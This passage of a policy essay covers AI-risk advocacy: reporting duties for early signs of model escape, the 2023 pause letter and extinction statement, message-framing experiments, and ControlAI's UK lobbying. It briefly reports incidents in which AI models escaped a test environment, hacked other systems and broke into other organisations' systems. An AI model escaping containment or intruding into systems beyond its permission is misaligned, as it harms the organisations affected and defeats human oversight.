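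An outsider could check that the law is in force, that the office has filled its posts and that it publishes a yearly count of reports. The count alone is not enough, because zero reports could mean that nothing happened or that events went unreported. Inspectors would have to compare a sample of each company's logs with its reports, and employees who report an event their employer kept quiet would need legal protection.

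This duty would give officials a measure of how often the early steps toward escape occur, but it would not stop a model from escaping. Officials would still have to decide in advance what to do about a bad report.

### Two texts from 2023

Two appeals published ten weeks apart in 2023 differed mainly in how much they asked for. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. More than 30,000 people signed. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter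 Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop other AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

The letter therefore specified a policy instrument and who should act, but it did not estimate the cost, and nobody could have verified the pause as written. There was no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used to train GPT-4. The institute had to rely on an outside estimate in the policy brief it published three weeks later.

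That brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, was much closer to a set of requests. The institute wanted governments to:

- require independent audits and certification of powerful systems before release;
- let companies use large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment;
- set up national AI agencies with the power to enforce their findings;
- make developers liable for harm;
- require watermarks in models, so that developers can trace leaks;
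- spend more on technical safety research;
- develop standards for identifying AI-generated content.

The brief was fairly specific in places. For example, it proposed that at least 25% of any national AI laboratory's resources go to safety projects. But it did not estimate the cost of any of the seven.

No company paused. A year later the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that companies had if anything sped up. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He may well have thought so in March, but he said it after the six months had run out. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute pointed to hearings in Congress,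 emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said in the same document that there had been a lot of talk and many photo opportunities, but no new laws.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May and asked only that reducing the risk be "a global priority". The aim given in its preamble was to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement named a failure and none of the other four things, which probably helped it attract signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed a letter that would have stopped work at their own companies.

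Officials took up the statement quickly. On 7 June the UK government (2023) announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited the statement when she called for a global panel of experts on AI, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in full when he announced an AI Safety Institute (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

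Much of what followed the two texts had begun before either was published. Sunak boasted of £100 million already invested in an AI taskforce, but his government had announced the taskforce in mid-March and the money in April. At the time, the government said the taskforce would build British AI capacity and try out the technology in public services, as well as work on safety. The two texts may have helped to shift it towards safety. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, and the member states had agreed in December 2022 that it should cover general-purpose AI. Eight days is also very little time to plan a summit, and Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement came out.

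The effects of two appeals made so close together also cannot be separated from each other, or from the shock of GPT-4. The clearest effect of the extinction statement is that leaders quoted it to support proposals they had chosen themselves. Sunak quoted it in a speech in which he also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". The institute he founded could test models but, unlike the agencies in the Future of Life Institute's brief, had no power to stop one. A warning without a request leaves the choice of response to whoever uses it. The pause letter failed to get its main demand, but the brief left a list that people could check later. When Aguirre checked it after a year, he found that most of it was still missing.

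### The range of requests in 2026

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out eleven priorities in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026). He looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, according to many views of AI, then narrows these to the ones too few people work on. About half of the eleven can serve as requests. The other columns of this table apply the procedure to those.

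| Request from Todd's list | Instrument | Who could grant it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research on aligning and controlling AI systems | Research money | Governments, foundations, companies | Signed grants, published results |
| Independent tests of the newest models | Testing body | Legislatures, or companies by agreement | A public report on each model |
| Reports on how well models can do AI research or act alone | Reporting duty | Legislatures | The law and a yearly count |
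| Red lines that trigger a planned emergency response | Standard | Companies, then regulators | A published plan and rehearsals |
| Chips that allow someone to locate and switch off a runaway system | Technical standard | Chipmakers and governments | The feature in chips on sale |
| A slowdown of a year or more when AI starts to speed up its own development | Pause | The United States and China | An agreed method of inspection |

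Todd's list includes, in some form, four of the Future of Life Institute's seven recommendations: testing, research money, tracking of computing power and protection against theft of models. He leaves out liability and the labelling of AI-generated content. He adds some requests that would be worth granting even if AI proved harmless, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases. Other items are not yet requests. For example, no single official could grant the "grand bargain" Todd wants, in which countries share the benefits of AI and agree not to race.

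### One simple demand or many narrow requests

The requests in the table would make poor protest slogans. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks this is a reason not to build a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that people join a movement for a specific demand and feel betrayed when its leaders change it. But useful AI policy has to change often, because the methods of building AI do. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, would now be campaigning for something unworkable.

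Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Leicht argues that leaders of a movement on AI risk could not show their followers why the demand had to change, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Measures that experts currently favour, such as transparency rules, are too small to excite a crowd. He would rather have separate groups that each speak for one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

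Part of this problem has a known solution. The European Union's AI law uses the 10²⁵ figure but lets the Commission change it without a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten its controls at regular reviews. Campaigners can ask for a duty and a review, and leave the number to the reviewers. But this does not help with the lack of excitement. Leicht's own alternative has a gap too, because young people, artists and trade unions would mostly press their own issues, and loss of control is not the main one for any of them.

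Supporters of a pause or ban favor demands that a crowd can remember. Fournes, who runs PauseAI, says that the demand "has to stay simple and legible". He also thinks a precise demand makes a movement harder for politicians to capture, whereas Leicht fears nearly the opposite. Fournes sees the pause as a way to build a constituency that could later support red lines or an international agency. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI makes a similarly short demand for a treaty banning AI that far surpasses people (Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as a promise by chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can rally only a limited number of people.

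Signature counts offer a little support for this. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. The statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter, but AI was far better known by then, and signing takes almost no effort.

Leicht also objects that a popular demand may succeed in the wrong form. In a 2026 post, *Press Play To Continue*, he predicted that a politically attractive pause would bind only the United States and leave out export controls and limits on companies' internal use of AI. He thinks this would be worse than no pause. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that American security officials would fight a one-sided pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this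 would require a movement strong enough to win over Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying the pause while they negotiate.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that allows a partial test of Leicht's warnings. It would impose a moratorium on AI data centres, which Sanders' office called "a reasonable pause". According to a summary quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post, it would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect humanity, workers and the environment from AI. Leicht was wrong about export controls in this case, but he also warned that other causes would attach themselves to a safety movement, and this bill does combine existential risk with labour and environmental demands. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the text more scattershot than Sanders' safety message. Sanders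 has since co-sponsored a direct ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

Leicht is more convincing about legal text, but his opponents are more convincing about crowds. They also raise a good question for people who ask only for audits and transparency, which is what happens if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous. Those people need an answer before anyone grants their request, and a planned response of the sort Todd describes is one.

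The broad demand also has to go through the five steps. After a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, Fournes and his colleagues divided their demand by who could act on it. They asked President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and asked the British prime minister to convene a summit on one. Neither request included a cost estimate or a way to verify compliance. Todd points out that a pause will not be practical without verification, so supporters of the broad demand could now make a narrow request for money to work out how inspectors would check one.

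## Which messages lead people to act

Campaigners who want officials to act on AI need people who will press for it. Every appeal to the public leads with some aspect of the problem, called the frame, such as jobs, children or extinction. Since 2023, campaign groups and academics have run experiments to find out which frames and messages work. Extinction came last in both experiments that compared many frames directly. But most of the experiments measured only what people thought of a message or said they would do, and a large British study in 2026 found that a message's effect on opinion is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

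### Choosing the best and worst message

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

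This method, called maximum difference scaling, avoids a problem with rating scales, where many people rate everything highly. For example, suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows.

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

A message's score is the number of times people chose it as "best" minus the number of times they chose it as "worst". In the real study, the sets of four messages kept changing. Each person saw each message three or four times on average, and the researchers could place all 18 on one scale.

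The scores in the example always add up to zero because each person picks one "best" and one "worst" message, so a message can score below zero even if all four work well. The table could look the same whether each message raised the share of people who sign a petition by about ten points or none raised it at all. Only a comparison with a control group that read no message could distinguish the two cases. The scores also don't show how strong the preferences are. If all 100 people liked the jobs message very slightly more than the others, it would score +100.

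Jobs had the highest average score in the real study, followed by children. The three messages about children scored similarly, so exact wording matters less for a campaigner who picks that theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. It was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

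Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence can pull down the average. In mental health, a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. The extinction messages may have been weak sentences too. The moderate result for weapons suggests that Americans did not dismiss catastrophe as such, since a weapon of mass destruction is a catastrophe that people can picture.

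Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they are inferring that these findings apply to AI, and have no direct experimental evidence for it. Their focus groups also point to a problem with the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

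All four authors work in advocacy or close to it: two at Seismic, one at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote the messages, and the results support a change of strategy they were arguing for. That doesn't justify rejecting the ranking, but a second study by other people, using a different method, would be useful.

### A British trial with a real petition

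Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in March 2026. In its randomised trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, reported how willing they were to act and could sign a real petition for AI regulation. More than a quarter signed. The group had preregistered the trial, putting its plan on record in advance, which made it harder to pick whichever analysis gave the most striking answer.

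On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These numbers cannot be percentages of people, since it is implausible that everyone who read about environmental harms acted. The index probably sets the strongest harm at 100 and scores the others relative to it. An index like this ranks the harms and shows roughly how far apart they are, but it does not show how many signatures separated first from last. That difference could be small even if the scores differ widely.

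Chance could account for some of the gap in signatures. Social Change Lab planned experiments with eight groups, each reading different material, in an earlier funding application on Manifund, a website where donors back projects. If the trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter signing, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five or six percentage points between two groups of that size.

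Both rankings depend on which harms the researchers included. Jobs came first in the American study, but its six themes did not include the environment. Social Change Lab tested damage to relationships but had no separate category for harm to children. Both studies tested jobs and extinction, and jobs scored well above extinction in both countries, even though the researchers and methods were different. This is fairly good evidence that extinction is a weaker frame than jobs for the general public. The high score for the environment also fits the petitions against data centres, where the harm is nearby and a council can stop it.

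Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the British climate protest movement, and the lab's donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, so its finding that environmental harms ranked first deserves some extra scrutiny. Preregistration helps, but it does not prevent a researcher from writing one text better than another.

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that the group also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Weapons that choose their own targets are frightening, but few people know what they personally could do about them. A group's ranking of threats can therefore differ from its ranking of reasons to act.

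### Fear, hope and the other side's arguments

The themes in those two studies differ in both subject and tone. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, kept the subject the same and varied the tone. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read no article.

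The fearful article raised people's estimate of existential risk the most. The share who chose 7, "extremely high", on a 7-point scale was 9% after the fearful article and 2% in the control group. The fearful article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation by a federal agency. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Readers found the hopeful article more credible than the fearful one, and were more likely to think regulation would work after reading it.

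The fearful article and the hopeful article each slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risk and to talk about it, but Johanna did not check whether anyone did. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader pointed out that because she used only one article for each emotion, something else about the articles might explain the differences.

In another experiment, Tabi Ward and colleagues showed 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one short story each about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, and the stories with a victim raised it more than the statistics did, according to *If trying to communicate about AI risks,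 make it vivid*. Campaigners on existential risk have no victims to describe, which is one reason the existential risk frame is at a disadvantage.

Messages about extinction can still raise people's estimate of the danger. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), Alexia Georgiadis reported that 500 people's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they watched a video or read an article about the risk. Her employer, the Existential Risk Observatory, aims to raise awareness of such risks. The study had no control group, and participants answered the same question shortly before and after seeing material that clearly presented the risk as serious, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

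A poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that this is a serious problem. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll's four rounds, which included about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. One of the eleven was a dummy that claimed to be about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

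The dummy argument ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, but third from the top when people rated how compelling the arguments were. If people can find an argument about music compelling as evidence of doom, their ratings are unreliable evidence of what will move them. This weakens the American ranking, which is based on people's choices of the most and least compelling message. The poll was small and informal, and its organisers call it "scrappy".

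In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 points, compared with 6.8 in Georgiadis's study. The first round had only 40 people, and the organisers did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments. But any real campaign on AI will face counterarguments from its opponents, and hardly any of the experiments here included them.

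The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it often. It told people that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. A reader of the post suggested that the figure itself lowered people's estimates, which is plausible because half of the participants had started at 11% or more. The median estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were similarly low, so citing them could have the same effect on people who already think the risk is higher.

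### Specific rules and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the American research firm held in late July and in August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to record their reactions from moment to moment as they listened to a script. The scripts began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and finally to six policies.

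The six policies were:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- a duty on companies to report worrying incidents;
- a switch to turn AI off in a crisis;
- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- more say for citizens over data centres.

Respondents supported specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked these policies more than the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them. A campaigner who wants a testing body or a reporting duty may therefore not need to convince people of the extinction risk first.

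The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story emerged of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious replaced the warnings with this story. Most respondents had not heard it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

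However, besides introducing the incident, Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that it is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and respondents then brought up films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Perhaps this admission made the idea easier to accept. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another, so the firm's account is better for generating ideas than for measuring effects. A proper test would give a random half of a large sample the warnings and the other half the incident, and keep everything else the same.

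### Why changed opinions may not lead to action

A message can change people's minds without leading them to act, and it can prompt action from people who were already worried. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 already worry about AI. One message persuades 20 of the other 40 to take the problem more seriously, but none of them signs a petition. A second message changes nobody's opinion, but gives the worried 60 a link and a reason to sign today, and 12 of them do. Only the first message would appear to work in a poll on attitudes, and only the second in a count of signatures.

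Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found this pattern in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, formerly Sunak's AI Safety Institute. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition or, in the control group, with one that discussed a neutral subject. They counted as signers only if they went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty, farm animals and facial recognition.

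The conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers also compared different versions of the chatbot, 15 in the first experiment and eight in the second, and found almost no relationship between how much a version changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

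The correlations alone cannot show that opinion and action are unrelated, because they come from too few versions to be precise. With 15 data points, a measured value of 0.05 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The versions also differed little in the number of signatures they received, so there was little variation to explain.

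In the first experiment, the researchers told some chatbots to fill the conversation with facts and evidence about the issue. These chatbots raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots with other persuasive instructions, but they won no more signatures (12 points against 13). In the second experiment, the fact-based approach increased signatures by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act increased them by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the techniques increased them by 23.7 points.

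Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause before, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. If the pattern holds for AI, campaigners would gain more by getting the many people who are already worried to act than by making more people worried.

None of the petitions concerned loss of control of AI, and signing a petition takes little effort. The researchers also paid people to take part, so outside a survey many would have closed the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people's attention may be the harder problem for a campaign.

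Climate researchers have the largest body of evidence on which messages lead people to act. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. Academics and campaigners had proposed the messages in an open competition. The study measured three types of action: raising public awareness, for example by joining a group; influencing politics, for example by writing a letter that the researchers delivered to the person's representative; and giving or moving money.

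The most consistently effective message was that collective action on climate had worked before and that taking part would make people feel good. It increased action by up to 10 percentage points. A message about keeping America's landscapes pure and sacred also did well, including among Republicans. One about the shared guilt of rich countries had no significant effect on any of the actions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Madalina Vlasceanu, a senior author, told the newspaper that she had long assumed people had to be scared into acting, but "it doesn't work" for collective action.

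This seems to contradict Johanna's result that fear increased support for a pause, but she asked for opinions and intentions, while the climate researchers offered people something to do. The subjects also differ, because most Americans have heard about climate change for decades and need no explanation of the danger. Climate campaigners can point to past successes, such as the American climate law of 2022. Campaigners on loss of control have few, so it would be hard to copy the most effective climate message honestly.

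Some actions in the climate study were only promises, and others took a few minutes. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, an earlier study in 63 countries, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues found that no message increased tree planting, the most effortful behaviour they measured, and several reduced it. A message that gets signatures may not get people to attend a meeting, which takes more effort.

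### What a campaigner can conclude

A campaigner should choose the action first, then test messages by counting how many people take it. An organisation with a mailing list can do this cheaply by sending different messages to random parts of the list. One part should get the request with no framing, so that the organisation learns whether any of the messages helps as well as which works best.

A test on a small contact list can detect only large differences between messages. By a standard rule of thumb, each message must go to about 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² people, where *p* is the share who act and *d* is the difference to detect. Distinguishing a 5% response rate from a 6% one takes roughly 8,300 people per message. With 1,000 people per message, a test would reliably detect only gaps of about three percentage points or more. Many campaigns will be better off relying on larger studies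 than on their own tests.

The evidence favours writing to people who already worry, and giving them one thing to do and a time to do it. The message doesn't need many facts. It is safest to open with a harm that people recognise, and a documented incident is probably better than a warning about the future. The request should name a rule, since the focus groups liked specific rules more than regulation in general. The message should also say why the action could work, with a real example if there is one. Before sending it to thousands of people, it is worth testing it against the best reply an opponent could make.

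The evidence doesn't justify avoiding messages about extinction altogether. The two rankings average over the whole public, but a movement needs only a small minority. If one person in 50 found extinction by far the strongest reason to act, the message would still come last in both studies, yet in a country of 50 million adults it would have a million potential supporters. Nobody has shown that such a group exists, or that it would be more committed than people who join because of jobs or data centres.

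### The case against leading with immediate harms

The harder objection to starting with jobs or children is that it may succeed and still leave the largest risk untouched. People who campaign about children want protection for children, and legislators can satisfy them with an age limit on chatbots, after which the pressure goes away. For someone whose main worry is loss of control, that law could be worse than none, because it uses up public attention that may not return soon.

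Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns may stall at shallow measures such as parental controls, which calm the public without building any capacity to oversee AI, and that the industry may portray the campaigns as a moral panic. They hope that worries about jobs, children and mental health will add up to a broader demand for independent audits, safety tests, liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy became a single cause, "the environment", but call the comparison a heuristic rather than a prediction.

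Trippenbach and colleagues also point to internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023. These searches rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Search data are volatile, as the researchers acknowledge, and people who looked up regulation that month may have wanted only rules for chatbots. Still, one specific death seems to have led more people to look up regulation than three years of general warnings.

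Rules won by campaigning on immediate harms could also reduce existential risk, depending on what they cover. One test is what a rule would do about a model that escapes control inside the company that built it, before any customer has used it.

| Rule that a campaign on immediate harms could win | Would it cover an escape inside the company? |
|---|---|
| Age limit on AI companions | No |
| Retraining for people who lose their jobs | No |
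| Local veto over data centres | No, though it might slow construction |
| Safety tests before release | Only if they also apply to models in internal use |
| Liability for harm | Only after someone suffers harm |
| Duty to report incidents | Yes, if the law lists events of this kind |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, if it covers safety concerns as well as crimes |

The rules at the top of the table are closest to what frightens people, but they do nothing about loss of control. The rules lower down could help with it, mostly because of a clause that a parent or worker would have no reason to ask for. Someone has to include that clause in the request from the start.

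Leading with immediate harms is not the only route to rules on catastrophic AI risk, as California's 2025 laws show. The state passed one law on companion chatbots, largely to protect children, and another on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The second law followed a stronger bill on the same risks, which the governor had vetoed the year before. It did not grow out of the chatbot law, and it passed without a mass movement about extinction or anything else.

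Some defenders of blunt warnings also make a moral argument. When a critic of the study by Georgiadis objected to measuring success by how many people had a new nightmare, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory answered that people can handle their emotions and have a right to know. He said he knew nobody who wished they had not heard about climate change in the 1990s. This is a good reason to tell people the truth about the risk, but it does not mean every petition has to start there. Campaigners can also discuss both future risks and present harms, since Hoes and Gilardi found that telling people about future risks does not reduce their concern about present harms, according to Neuroscience News.

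The focus groups offer some hope for this combined approach, because their scripts started with jobs and children and ended with incident reports and government tests, which respondents supported. But agreeing with a policy in a focus group is easier than acting on it. None of the experiments varied the frame and the request together, so nobody knows whether a parent who reads about chatbots and children will sign in support of a reporting duty as readily as an age limit. An experiment could test this by showing people one of several frames and then randomly giving them either a narrow request or a structural one. This would not be expensive, since Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit all the participants for its planned message experiments in Britain and the United States.

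## Who delivers the message, and to whom

In almost all the experiments on AI messages, researchers paid people to read a text or talk to a chatbot. A campaign has to find its own audience and decide whether to address a few powerful people or the wider public. Campaigners on AI risk have mainly tried private briefings for legislators, public talks, paid work with online video makers, and protest.

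### Private briefings

ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), began writing to British lawmakers in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff did this work, meeting lawmakers, usually one at a time, to explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a short statement. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that in the first six months, just over a third of the people she briefed were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

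*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 125 lawmakers had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Since 48.5% of 160 is about 78, roughly 45 of the signatories must have signed by another route, such as email.

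This success rate is surprising because extinction did badly as a message to the general public. ControlAI (2026) tells lawmakers about it "without mincing words". Meeting someone in person may help, and a lawmaker who accepts a meeting is probably curious already. The statement was also fairly easy to sign. Signers called superintelligence a threat to national security and asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI did not compare these briefings with ones about jobs or children, so its figures show only that blunt talk of extinction does not put off every lawmaker.

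ControlAI's spending on the briefings is not public, but three people worked on them for 16 months, or four person-years in total. At a guess of £100,000 per person per year, the cost would be £400,000, or about £3,200 per signatory. This excludes the cost of the rest of the organisation, which had 9 to 15 employees in all.

lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft. Their figures for four of the campaigns allow a check.

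| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Signatures per year | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | None yet |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | None |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Referendum in 2016 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

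ControlAI gathered signatories quickly, especially given its small staff and unfamiliar subject. But 32 of them sit in devolved legislatures and cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Without them, its rate is about 70 signatories a year. The number of signatures is also a poor predictor of whether a campaign will get its law. Zero Hour collected nearly twice as many as ControlAI and has no law. The People's Pledge collected fewer than ControlAI and got its referendum, though 61% of the public had wanted one before the campaign began and 81 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the issue.

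### What Parliament has done since

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened the first debate, in which peers heard a call for Britain to prevent superintelligence from being developed on its soil, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Lord Hunt, who secured the second debate, thanked ControlAI for its support, so the group can fairly claim some of the credit.

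Several peers shared Lord Hunt's worry but doubted that an international moratorium was feasible, as Parallel Parliament's transcript shows. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term because of President Trump. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it would be unenforceable. He wanted the government to consult on a narrower law that would compel companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute, which currently tests them only with the companies' agreement.

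In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with ControlAI's help. It would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and required data centres to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it. Eleven MPs supported it and the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons passed the bill in June. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* again named ControlAI as a backer. The government rejected the idea, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

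On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can get round or disable the human authorities. This definition avoids a threshold that goes out of date, such as a number of arithmetic operations, but officials would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had finished building it.

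Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If most of them were among the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, ControlAI kept most of its support when it asked for more. The government refused, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help.

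In October the government added its own clause to the cyber bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine it. Around the start of December, when the bill had still not become law, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

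This clause is closer to an enforceable duty than anything ControlAI had won directly, but the group deserves at most a small share of the credit. The government had rejected the ban and the shutdown power that ControlAI proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave ministers a reason to act whatever ControlAI did. Burnham cited the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and did not mention campaigners. Still, Sobel and ControlAI had spent seven months trying to add powers over AI to this bill, and may have made it the obvious place to put them.

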